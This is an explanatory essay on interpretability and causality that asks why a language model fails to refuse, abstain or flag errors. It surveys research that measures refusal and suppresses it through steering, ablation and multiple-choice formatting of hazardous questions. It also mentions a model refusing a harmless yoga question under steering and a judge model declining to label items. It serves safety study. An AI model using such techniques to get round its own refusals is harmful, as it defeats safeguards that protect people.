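# Explaining why a language model did not produce a behaviour

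## What it means that a model did not do something

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. Companies build chat assistants, coding tools and research agents on such programs, and auditors check how those products behave. Auditors often want to know why a model did not do something, such as refuse a request that its developer forbids, admit that it did not know an answer instead of making one up, or tell anyone that the spreadsheet it used to finish a job was faulty.

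These questions concern refusal, abstention and flagging. A model refuses when it declines a request as harmful or forbidden. It abstains when it declines to answer because the answer is unknown or the question has no answer. It flags a problem when it tells the user or an overseer that something is wrong, or records this in a log. It can flag a problem and still carry out the task.

"It did not refuse" is vaguer than it sounds, and a good part of the work is specifying what it means. The causes are inside the model and the transcript does not show them, so some technical background is needed first.

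### How a model produces a response

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A formula known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a token's probability can fall even if its logit stays the same. Suppose only two tokens matter: "I", as in "I can't help with that", with a logit of 2, and "Here", as in "Here are the steps", with a logit of 1. The probability of "I" is then about 73%. If the logit of "Here" rises to 3, the probability of "I" falls to about 27%, although its logit is still 2.

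The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token. Otherwise it picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one.

A language model passes its input text through a stack of layers to produce logits. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard description. Each token has a "residual stream", a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of that token. Every layer adds to the numbers in this list, using attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network that works on one position at a time. The model computes the logits from the list that results from the last layer. These lists are the model's internal activity.

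### Reading and changing internal activity

A list of a few thousand numbers is a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which one property varies. Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal by taking the difference between a model's average activity over 128 harmful instructions and its average over 128 harmless ones.

A feature is a pattern of activity in the model that stands for something recognisable, such as "harmful request". To find features, researchers train a second network to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of up to 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at any one token. People then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. These labels are educated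 guesses, and *Circuit Tracing* reports that its own are often too coarse.

A method that takes less work is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property off the model's internal activity. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tried this on four reasoning models, which write out their "thinking" before they answer. From the activity at the first thinking token, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so 0.5 is guessing.) A probe given only the text of that token did little better than guessing. So the internal activity contained information about the refusal before the model had written any visible reasoning, but a probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

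An attribution graph comes closer to showing which features a model uses, because it shows which active features contributed to one output token and by how much. The weight of each arrow is the source feature's activity times the strength of its connection to the target. Ameisen and colleagues gave a small model a prompt ending in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph showed two routes to that token. Features for "plays" and "sport" raised the logits of sports in general, while features for Jordan activated others that raised the logit of basketball and lowered that of football. By default the graph contains only active features, so it doesn't show a signal that never formed. To look for such signals, Ameisen and colleagues ran pairs of prompts, one about Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked for features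 that were active in only one of the two.

All of this is observation. To test a causal claim, researchers can interfere with the model in several ways while it runs.

Steering adds a direction or a feature to a model's activations. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to a model that a user had asked about the physical benefits of yoga, it declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a write-up of a two-week research sprint, reports that a small Google model normally answers when asked for a strategy for hugging a person. With a "sexual content" feature added to its activations on the prompt, the model refused, citing sexually explicit material. In the write-up's three-stage sketch of refusal, earlier layers determine whether the request calls for refusal, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and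 later layers use that result to produce the apology. Only the middle stage is well understood, and later work has complicated the idea that a single direction is responsible for refusal.

Ablation means removing something to see what changes. In the basketball case, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features sharply reduced the logit for "basketball" but had little effect on the other group, as one would expect if the two routes run in parallel.

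Patching copies activity from one run into another. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) explains it with two requests that differ in one word, asking for instructions to build either a bomb or a cake. The reply to the bomb request begins with "I" (as in "I am sorry"), and the reply to the cake request begins with "Here". The researcher runs the harmful request up to some layer, replaces the activity there with activity from the harmless run, and lets the model continue. If the first token shifts from "I" towards "Here", the activity at that layer carried at least part of what made the replies differ.

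### Why the first token often stands in for the refusal

Both tokens in that example are first tokens, and this is no accident. Writing out a full response and then judging it is slow, especially for an experiment with thousands of interventions. Arditi and colleagues noticed that each chat model has a few stock ways to begin a refusal. They therefore made a list R of opening tokens for each model, often just "I", and added up their probabilities at the start of the response:

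P_refusal = Σ_{t in R} p(t)

Their score is the log-odds of refusal, log(P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal)), which is zero when the response is as likely to start with a refusal as not.

The shortcut works well for the models of that period. In *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, Llama-3 8B Instruct gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests and spreads probability more evenly on harmless ones. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

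The opening of a response also affects the rest of it. Qi and colleagues tested the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, and it gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they made it begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Text that begins with a refusal tends to continue refusing, and a model can learn this from ordinary prose. The researchers also compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

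This measure is still only a stand-in for refusal. For a newer small Llama model, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the opening "I can't" covers about 88% of refusals, but that its probability separates refusals from other responses with an AUROC of only 0.764, which is too low to be reliable for any single prompt. "I" alone is a weaker indicator, since "I'd be happy to help" starts the same way. Yeo and colleagues state that refusal spans several tokens and call the one-token measure a proxy. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to open every response with a special marker, one for refusals and one for answers, but still used another model to judge the text, because even a marker trained for this purpose does not guarantee that the text will match it.

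The layer where a refusing word becomes the top prediction may not be where the model "decides" to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces 17 refusals through the layers of a model. "Sorry" was not the top prediction at layer 18 in any of them, but it was by layer 23 in all of them. According to the paper, this shows when the word takes the lead but does not locate a causal decision.

The shortcut is hardest to justify for reasoning models, because their first token is part of the thinking. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is still usually settled early. They cut the thinking off after its first fifth and sampled eight final responses from each cutoff point. The eight were mostly consistent in whether they refused.

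### What counts as a non-occurrence

A non-occurrence means that no passage within a given stretch S of a model's response belongs to a given class of outputs C. To state one, an auditor has to name both C and S, where S might run from token a to token b.

A response that contains no refusal of any kind contains no outright refusal, but a response with no outright refusal may still contain a partial one. Similarly, a behaviour absent from the whole response is absent from its first sentence, but it may be absent there and appear later. So an auditor can go from finding that a behaviour did not occur to finding that it did, using the same transcript, by widening the class of behaviours or lengthening the stretch of text examined.

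Researchers who count refusals do draw the class differently. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research prompts, *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals in English and Somali, and *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) looks at how users react to different kinds of refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) needed labels for experiments on internal activity. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, needed them to measure how consistently models refuse. Two common kinds of response fare like this:

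| Study | Deflects or redirects, no substance | On topic, but hedged or short on specifics |
|---|---|---|
| *RefusalBench* | Indirect refusal, left out of the headline rate | Partial compliance, left out of the headline rate |
| *SomaliBench Eval* | Refusal | Compliance, if concrete enough to advance the request |
| *Let Them Down Easy!* | Refusal | Refusal |
| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | Refusal | Refusal, if the actionable specifics are gone |
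| Larsen | Refusal | "Partial", a category of its own |

*SomaliBench Eval* treats warnings similarly, counting a safety warning alone as a refusal and the same warning followed by substantive instructions as compliance. None of these choices is a mistake. Someone who wants to know whether a user obtained dangerous material should look at the content, and can treat a vague answer as a refusal. Someone who wants to know whether the model's refusal mechanism engaged will find the same vague answer harder to classify, because it could come from that mechanism or from ignorance. The question "why did it not refuse?" may therefore have a false premise under another scheme, which could count the same response as a refusal.

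The stretch of text examined matters just as much. If a model writes a paragraph on the history of a poison and then declines to discuss its preparation, the refusal appears in the whole response but not in the first paragraph. Experimenters also cut responses off to limit costs. Arditi and colleagues let their models write up to 512 tokens and Yeo and colleagues 256, so a refusal that begins at token 300 would appear only in the first study's records. Ri and colleagues label only the final response, so they count a model that reasons towards refusing and then complies as not having refused.

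The output examined for a behaviour can be as short as a single token. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from a benchmark of hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge in two forms. In the open form, they sampled ten responses per question and looked for refusal phrases. In the multiple-choice form, they read only the next token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. Questions that the model refused in most of its open-form responses drew almost no refusals in multiple-choice form.

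The multiple-choice format seems to have changed what the model computed, as well as ending the observed output before the point where it might have refused. When the questions were open-ended, the model mostly refused them, and its internal activity had an alignment of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, where 1 is perfect alignment. When the same questions were multiple choice, the alignment was around 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless controls. The pattern was much weaker in a second model, where Epifantsev and colleagues call it suggestive.

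### When the detector misses the refusal

A person or a program has to decide whether a passage belongs to the class. The oldest method searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It is fast, but it misses refusals more often than it mislabels other responses as refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models and agreed on 94 refusals. A search for 31 stock phrases found 53 of these and missed 41, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. It wrongly flagged four other responses as refusals.

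The phrase list labelled 143 responses as non-refusals, but 41 of them were refusals. Missing refusals is the worse kind of error for anyone studying non-refusals, because in more than a quarter of these cases an auditor would be trying to explain a non-refusal that did not occur.

How accurately phrase matching detects refusals depends on the models and the prompts. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a phrase list detected 36% of the refusals in a set of 50 hand-labelled responses, while a classifier model detected 84%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, on a set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless lookalikes, phrase matching agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time and a trained classifier 96.3%. The human labellers in that study disagreed with each other about responses that complied in part, so a better detector will not fully solve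 the problem there, because it comes from how refusal is defined.

A model can refuse without using any refusing words. The coding scheme in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) has a category for this, implicit non-compliance, in which a reader can infer that the model declined. A refusal may also contain no text, since *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that providers may mark a response as declined in a separate status field and send back an empty message. In both cases, a program that searches the message for "I cannot" will record that the model did not refuse.

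Most recent studies use a second language model as the judge, which works much better. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, GPT-4o caught 89.4% of the refusals. But the judge in *SomaliBench Eval* declined to process 34 of 800 items, apparently because the material triggered its own safety training, and a native speaker had to label those by hand.

### Absence and omission

An omission is the absence of a behaviour that someone expected or some rule required. Most things a model does not do are not omissions in this sense. A model that gives a pasta recipe also does not refuse, warn about terrorism or answer in Welsh, and nobody wants an explanation for those absences.

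A behaviour can be "expected" in two senses, and one can hold without the other. People may predict it, as when a model has refused every request of a certain kind so far and they count on it to refuse the next. It may also be required by a developer's policy, an operator's instructions or ordinary standards of honesty. If a model has never flagged an error in a spreadsheet, nobody who knows this predicts that it will flag one tomorrow. Its instructions may still require it to flag errors, in which case not flagging one is an omission.

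The absence of the same behaviour can therefore be a failure in one case and a success in another. Ri and colleagues test their models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 benign ones. An answer without a refusal counts as a failure on a harmful prompt and a success on a benign one. The difference comes from the prompts' labels, which reflect people's view of what the model ought to have done, and not from anything in the response itself. An auditor who asks why a model "failed" to refuse should state that view before giving an explanation.

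### One response and a rate

Suppose a model refuses a request 90 times in 100, but an auditor sends the request once and gets an answer. Why did the model not refuse?

How much chance can explain depends on what the response is compared with. If the question is why the model did not refuse in that one response, the answer may just be chance. At the first token, the start of a refusal had a probability of 0.9, and the random draw picked a different token. Until that draw, the model's activity was the same as in the 90 runs that ended in refusal. If the question is why the model refuses this request 90% of the time and a similar one 100% of the time, chance does not explain the difference. The two requests produce different logits, and something inside the model causes that difference.

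A few samples are weak evidence of how often a model does something, so it is easy to mistake a rare behaviour for one that never occurs. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, twenty tries will produce at least one answer about 88% of the time. If it refuses 10% of the time, ten tries will produce no refusals about 35% of the time. Epifantsev and colleagues label a question "never" refused after zero refusals in ten runs, which is reasonable for sorting questions but does not show that the model never refuses them.

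Larsen measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful prompt. He gave 876 prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected twenty responses to each prompt from each model, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one verdict (refusal, partial answer or compliance). For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the overall verdict from all twenty 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at the highest temperature.

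Those figures slightly overstate how inconsistent the models are, because the judge is inconsistent too. Even under greedy decoding, where the same prompt should give the same text, the verdict changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to noise in the judge. Two judges that labelled the same responses agreed 89.1% of the time, and their labels gave flip rates of 32% and 27% for Llama. The models are also small by today's standards, and frontier systems may be more consistent.

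Instability varied with the type of request. In the Llama data, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed. None of the self-harm requests were unstable, though there were only 15 of them. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves open whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. If so, the responses vary most where training didn't make clear whether the model should refuse.

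### Explaining a silence, learning from it, and blaming someone for it

Explaining why a model did not do something means identifying the cause. People often want instead to draw a conclusion from the absence of the behaviour. For example, if a model reviews a spreadsheet and flags nothing, they may want to know whether that is evidence that the spreadsheet is sound.

When a model does not flag an error in a spreadsheet, the chance that the spreadsheet contains one depends on rates, and hardly at all on the mechanism behind the model's silence. Suppose one spreadsheet in five contains a serious error, and the model flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. If it does not flag a spreadsheet, the chance of an error falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 5%. If the model flags only 20% of the faulty ones, the chance falls only to about 18%. An auditor can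 calculate this without knowing anything about the model's features or directions. Even a complete account of why the model did not flag one file would not supply the rates needed for the calculation.

The absence of a behaviour can also be evidence about the model. A model that does not refuse a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. The mechanism matters a great deal because the transcript can look the same in both cases.

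Assigning blame is a further step that requires a standard and someone answerable to it. Suppose the model never received the spreadsheet's last tab, which contained the error, because the software around it cut the file short. That fully explains why the model didn't flag the error. The client, who had paid for a check of the whole file, would still consider this an omission, but it is hard to see what the model could have done better. The fault lies with whoever built the software, or perhaps with whoever decided that nobody needed to look at its output. Finding the cause helps to settle who is at fault, but a cause need not involve anyone doing something wrong.

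## How explaining a non-occurrence differs from explaining an occurrence

The standard mathematical definition of a cause suggests that explaining a non-occurrence is the same kind of task as explaining an occurrence. However, an investigator can work backwards from the words of a refusal to whatever produced them, but has no event to start from if the model did not refuse.

### The case for no difference

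A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that computes its value from the rest. For a chat assistant, one variable might be "refused", set to 1 if the assistant refused and 0 if it did not. The mathematics does not treat 1 as an event and 0 as the absence of one. A modeller could just as well call the variable "complied", swap the values and adjust the equations.

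The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, which is the cause of one particular outcome (why David got cancer) as opposed to a general law (smoking causes cancer). Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simplified version. A fact or set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- X = x and the outcome both hold in the actual case;
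- the outcome would not hold if X had some other value while a suitable set of other variables (possibly none) kept their actual values;
- no smaller part of X = x meets these two conditions.

We can account for backup causes by holding some variables fixed. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. The bottle would have broken even without her throw, so a test that only asks what would have happened without it fails to identify it as a cause. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause.

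On this definition, "harm recognised = 0" can cause "refused = 0", just as "harm recognised = 1" can cause "refused = 1". One of Halpern's examples concerns a death that did not happen. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Both facts would have had to change for the man to die, because his death required poison and no antidote. Under Halpern's definition, the two facts together are the cause of his survival, and each alone is only part of a cause. The same is true of a forest fire when a match and a lightning bolt were each enough to start it.

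Database researchers have applied one causal framework to both occurrences and non-occurrences. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010) defines "Why-So" causes for results that a search returned and "Why-No" causes for results that it did not return.

This symmetry has a limit. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that the equations alone do not capture people's judgments about causes, and added a theory of what normally happens. That addition could make occurrences and non-occurrences asymmetric again, but the asymmetry would depend on what people regard as normal, not on whether a variable equals 0 or 1.

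### One route and every route

The argument for a real difference starts from the fact that a behaviour can often come about in several ways. Take an invented model, far simpler than any real one, that refuses under this rule:

R = (H and T) or (K and T) or F

H means the model recognised the request as harmful. K means a trigger word set off a refusal signal, whether or not the request was harmful. T means refusal signals reach the output. F means the model has a standing instruction to decline everything on this topic.

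Call a set of facts a minimal explanation if it guarantees the outcome whatever the other variables are, and if every fact in it is needed. The minimal explanations are:

| Outcome | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| Refusal | {H, T}, {K, T}, {F} |
| No refusal | {not T, not F}, {not H, not K, not F} |

To explain a refusal, an auditor needs to find only one completed route. If there was a standing instruction (F), for example, the auditor doesn't need to check whether the model recognised any harm. To explain a non-refusal, the auditor has to show why every route failed. If T failed, neither of the two routes through it could be completed, and only F is left to rule out. If T was working, then H, K and F must all have been absent. Every explanation of a non-refusal therefore includes "not F", even if nobody involved had thought about standing instructions.

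Each list determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if dropping any member would leave some set without one. The minimal hitting sets of {H, T}, {K, T} and {F} are {T, F} and {H, K, F}. The set {T, F} is a hitting set because T belongs to the first two sets and F to the third. The set {H, T, F} is also a hitting set, but it isn't minimal because H can be dropped. Putting "not" in front of each member of the two minimal hitting sets gives the list of explanations for non-refusal. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of {T, F} and {H, K, F} are {H, T}, {K, T} and {F}.

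Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved a general result of this kind for machine-learning classifiers. A "why" explanation is a smallest set of input features that fixes the prediction, and a "why not" explanation is a smallest set whose values would have to change to get a different prediction. For any input, the explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the other kind. In the invented model, this gives the two lists above for a run in which H, K, T and F all hold. The proof uses 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls the relation instrumental for listing explanations of both kinds.

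So the two complete lists contain the same information. If a list of explanations for an occurrence omits a route, the explanations on it are still correct, but an explanation of a non-occurrence derived from it can be wrong. Suppose the auditor doesn't know about trigger words and lists only {H, T} and {F}. Both still correctly explain a refusal. But the hitting sets are now {T, F} and {H, F}, so the auditor will wrongly conclude that a model that recognised no harm and had no standing instruction could not have refused, when a trigger word could still have made it refuse.

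It is easy to overlook one of several routes to an outcome. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook example that predicts from four two-valued features whether a user will read or skip a book. The rules predict "skip" for anything long, and for anything short that is a follow-up by an unknown author. They predict "read" for everything else. For a short book in a new thread by a known author, the paper gives "short and new" as the only explanation of "read", but "short and by a known author" also guarantees it. Someone who relied on the single explanation would wrongly infer that turning the book into a follow-up would change the prediction to "skip".

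### When one missing step is enough

A non-occurrence becomes easier to explain than an occurrence when the behaviour can only happen through one long series of steps. Suppose a model can report an error in a spreadsheet only by opening the right tab, reading the figures, comparing them with the total, noticing the mismatch, judging it worth mentioning and putting it in the summary. Explaining why it reported the error requires all six steps, but if it didn't report the error, one missing step, such as never opening the tab, is enough to explain why.

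If a model can produce a behaviour by five routes of three steps each, and no two routes share a step, a minimal explanation of why the behaviour occurred lists the three steps of one route. There are five such explanations. A minimal explanation of why it did not occur lists one failed step from each route, which makes five facts, and there are 3⁵ = 243 such explanations. If all five routes end in the same step, the failure of that step is enough to explain the non-occurrence.

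Whether a model's routes to refusal converge is an empirical question. If nearly every refusal passes through a single direction in the model's activations, as Arditi and colleagues proposed, then weak activity along that direction would explain why the model didn't refuse. This explanation would be shallow, because the auditor would next want to know why the activity was weak, and would have to examine all the routes that lead into that direction to find out. Later evidence that refusal involves more than one direction makes even this shallow explanation less secure.

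How much there is to explain also depends on how the missing behaviour is described. Explaining why a response contains no refusal of any kind, including partial and indirect ones, means considering more routes to a refusal than explaining why it does not open with "I can't". A longer text also adds routes, because a refusal could have started at any position. Someone explaining a refusal at token 300 can concentrate on that token and what led up to it, while someone explaining why 500 tokens contain no refusal has to cover all 500.

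Explaining an absence is also different from repairing it. Take a run of the invented model in which T was working and H, K and F were all absent. A minimal explanation of the non-refusal has to cite all three absences, yet supplying any one of the three would have produced a refusal. On Halpern's definition each absence is a cause in its own right. (If T had failed too, supplying H alone would have changed nothing, which makes experiments harder.)

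For databases, making a missing result appear can even be easier than removing an unwanted one. In *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs*, Comer and Tannen (2026) study how to change a database as little as possible so that a missing result appears. For a fixed query in a broad family, the time needed to find the smallest change grows moderately with the size of the database. Finding the smallest change that removes an unwanted result is NP-hard even for some simple queries, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This fits the one-route argument, because a result appears once one route is complete but disappears only when every route is broken.

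Comer and Tannen also point out that deleting a result from a query is the same as inserting it into the query's negation. Negating a simple "there is some route" query gives an "every route fails" query, so the difference in difficulty comes from the form of the query, not from whether a result is missing or unwanted.

### How debuggers and databases answer "why not"

Ko and Myers (2010), in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output*, report that "why not" questions are often the majority of the questions software developers ask, and that the debugging tools of the time did not let developers ask them. Their tool, the Whyline, records a program's run and lets the developer click on the output and choose a question about it.

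The Whyline answers a "why did" question by tracing a recorded event back through its causes. For a "why didn't" question, it finds the instructions in the code that could have produced the missing result. If three lines of code could have enabled a button, it analyses each line separately and combines the answers.

The Whyline first checks whether the line of code did run, because developers often misread what happened on the screen. If it didn't run, the tool goes through a fixed set of possible reasons. Perhaps no other code calls that part of the program, or the code that calls it never ran. An error may have skipped the line, the program may have stopped early, or a condition may have evaluated to the wrong value. If the line didn't run because an earlier instruction didn't run, the tool repeats the analysis on that instruction. On two debugging tasks, developers using the Whyline were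 three times as successful as developers with ordinary debuggers and worked twice as fast.

Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic give a smaller example from databases in *PUG* (2018). They describe a table of train connections among four cities and a query for journeys that are possible with exactly one change but not directly. New York to Seattle is in the results because a traveller can change in Washington or Chicago, and either would be enough. Seattle to New York is not in the results. To explain why, the system tries each of the four cities as the place to change and shows which connections are missing.

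The system's diagrams show both the one-route argument and its reversal. A result occurs if any one derivation succeeds, so it is missing only when all of them fail. Each derivation, however, needs all its conditions to hold, so a single unmet condition makes it fail.

The system has to check only four cities because of what database researchers call the closed-world assumption. It uses only values that appear in the database or the query, and treats any connection missing from the table as nonexistent. Without a limit like this, the search might never end. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (2019) describes a system for a rule-based language in which a missing result can have infinitely many failed derivations. That system cannot determine which of them matters to the user, so the user has to guide it to a relevant one.

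*Diagnosing Missing Events in Distributed Systems with Negative Provenance* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2014) applies the approach to computer networks. ("Provenance" here means the record of what led to a result.) In its main example, a web server stops receiving requests. Requests could reach the server only through one switch, which would forward a request if the request arrived there, a rule existed for forwarding it, and no higher-priority rule applied. The first two conditions held, but the third failed because a rule meant for another kind of traffic was too general and also matched the web requests. The investigator can then trace an event that did occur, the installation of the faulty rule.

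According to Wu and colleagues, explaining an event means following the one chain of events that led to it, while explaining a missing event means considering every chain that could have produced it. They also attach a time interval to each missing event, because a packet's failure to arrive lasts for a period rather than happening at one moment. If several conditions of one rule fail, their system reports only one sufficient reason to keep the explanation short. They note that someone who wanted to make the event happen would need to know all the failed conditions.

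Missing events are common in practice. Wu and colleagues read two months of posts on three mailing lists about network problems. The first symptom was that something had failed to happen in 52%, 74% and 83% of the diagnostic posts on the three lists. Discussions of these cases were longer and more often ended without a clear cause.

All these systems have an explicit list of rules to search. The Whyline has the program's code, but Ko and Myers warn that its "why didn't" answers are only as trustworthy as its map of which instructions can lead to which others. The method that builds this map misses some Java calls, so the tool may report that nothing calls a piece of code when something does.

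A neural network has no such list. Its weights determine every number it computes, so in one sense nothing about it is hidden. Ignatiev and colleagues say that their theorem covers any existing machine-learning model, with minor adaptations, because it requires only that the model be described in formal logic. But their explanations are sets of input features, and a "why" explanation must hold for every input that shares the features it cites. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Such an explanation would also be a list of tokens, which would not show whether the model recognised any harm.

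Researchers who study a model's internal activity get explanations in more useful terms, but they do not get a complete list of routes to a behaviour. An attribution graph shows only the routes active in one run. A dictionary of features contains the patterns that one training procedure found, and researchers cannot assume that no route runs through activity it leaves out. The routes may also not be separate, because signals in a network vary in strength and add up. Two weak signals might together produce a refusal that neither would produce alone.

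An auditor needs more evidence for some claims about a non-refusal than for others. Suppose that adding a harm signal to a run turns an answer into a refusal. The auditor can then claim that the model would have refused with that signal in place, even if other routes to refusal exist. The stronger claim, that the lack of a harm signal guaranteed the non-refusal, requires knowing that no other route was available.

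### Whether not refusing just is complying

Some people will object that a missing refusal needs no separate explanation. In their view, when the model wrote "Here are the steps" and carried on, not refusing just was writing that answer, so explaining the answer also explains why the model didn't refuse.

In *Omissions and Causal Explanations* (2007), the philosopher Achille Varzi argues that talk of human omissions is often negative talk about ordinary events. If Johnny went to the library when he should have cleaned his room, "Johnny's failure to clean his room" and "Johnny's visit to the library" can describe the same event. If that event made his mother angry, both descriptions correctly identify the cause, and explaining her anger doesn't require a separate event of not cleaning.

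This view fits language models rather well. A person who fails to clean a room may have been doing several things, or nothing in particular, but a model produces exactly one token at each step, so if the first token was not "I", it was some other specific token.

Even if there is only one event, there can be two questions about it. Varzi himself distinguishes reporting a cause from explaining something. A report stays true however the event is described, while an explanation also has to describe the event in a way that tells people what they wanted to know. The user's request for a list of steps may explain why the model wrote "Here", but it doesn't explain why the model did not refuse if the user also asked for a list of steps in the runs that ended in refusal.

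In the earlier example, the two possible first tokens were "I", with a logit of 2, and "Here", with a logit of 1. In a second run, "Here" still has a logit of 1 but "I" has dropped to 0, so the model now probably answers. The features that raised the logit of "Here" could be identical in both runs. An investigator who traced only those features would fully explain that logit but miss the only change, which was the lost support for "I".

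The redescription does help in other cases. If "Here" had risen instead, the change would be in the push towards answering, and an explanation of the compliance would largely explain the non-refusal too. An auditor cannot know in advance which kind of case it is, so the question has to mention both outcomes. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) formalises questions of the form "Why P but not Q?" by finding causes for both P and Q and comparing them.

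Another, simpler problem with the objection is that a model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily complied. It may have returned gibberish or answered a question nobody asked. Complying is only one way of not refusing, so asking why the model complied adds the question of why it didn't respond in one of the other ways.

Varzi doesn't think every omission can be redescribed as something the person did instead. If Johnny fails to turn off the gas and the house explodes, nothing he did instead, such as eating a sandwich and reading a book, caused the explosion. For Varzi, "the house exploded because Johnny didn't turn off the gas" is a true explanation that names no cause. It gives information about what the history of the explosion did not include. He treats "Johnny didn't turn off the gas because he forgot" similarly, although it explains an absence. Over a certain period, events at Johnny's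 house included no turning off of the gas because they included no remembering. "The model didn't refuse because it didn't recognise the harm" also explains one absence by another, and the auditor still has to show that recognising the harm would have led to a refusal.

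## Why the answer cites a missing or suppressed inhibitor

"The model didn't refuse because it didn't recognise the harm" is a typical explanation of a failed refusal. It names a signal that should have stopped the answer and was not there. Other explanations name a signal that was there until something cancelled it. An argument in five steps tries to show why explanations of failed refusals and abstentions so often look like this:

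1. Answering is the default, meaning what the model does when no special signal intervenes.
2. Refusing and abstaining stop the answer.
3. So "why did it not refuse?" amounts to "why did nothing stop the answer?"
4. What stops an answer is an inhibitor, an internal signal that makes a given output less likely.
5. So the explanation names an inhibitor that did not form, or one that something else suppressed.

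The argument works fairly well for a chat model that answers a harmful request, though even there its conclusion leaves out some possibilities. It works less well for abstention and badly for some other failures.

### Preventing a preventer

Suppose two pillars lean against each other and someone shoves one away, so that the other falls. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, uses this as an example of double prevention, in which one thing prevents a second from preventing a third, so the third happens. The shove removed the pillar that was preventing the fall, and gravity brought down the other pillar, which the shove never touched.

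The term "double prevention" comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, he describes a pilot on her way to bomb a target. An enemy fighter would have shot her down, but her escort shoots down the fighter first, and the bombing goes ahead. The bombing depends on the escort's shot, even though the shot has no physical effect on the bomber.

The lac operon, a well-known case from biology, is a group of genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to make enzymes for digesting lactose. In Woodward's simplified account in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, when there is no lactose, a repressor protein keeps the cell from transcribing the genes, which is the first step in making the enzymes. When lactose is present, it inactivates the repressor and the cell makes the enzymes. Genetics textbooks call this negative control, because lactose works by removing an obstacle.

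A failed refusal can have the same structure:

| Case | What goes ahead | What would have prevented it | What removes the preventer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillars | The second pillar falls | The first pillar | The shove |
| Lac operon | The cell makes the enzymes | The repressor | Lactose |
| Failed refusal | The model answers | The refusal signal | Whatever cancels that signal |

This describes a suppressed signal. A missing signal is simpler, because a model that never registered the harm had no refusal signal to suppress. Similarly, a mutant bacterium with a broken repressor gene makes the enzymes whether or not lactose is present.

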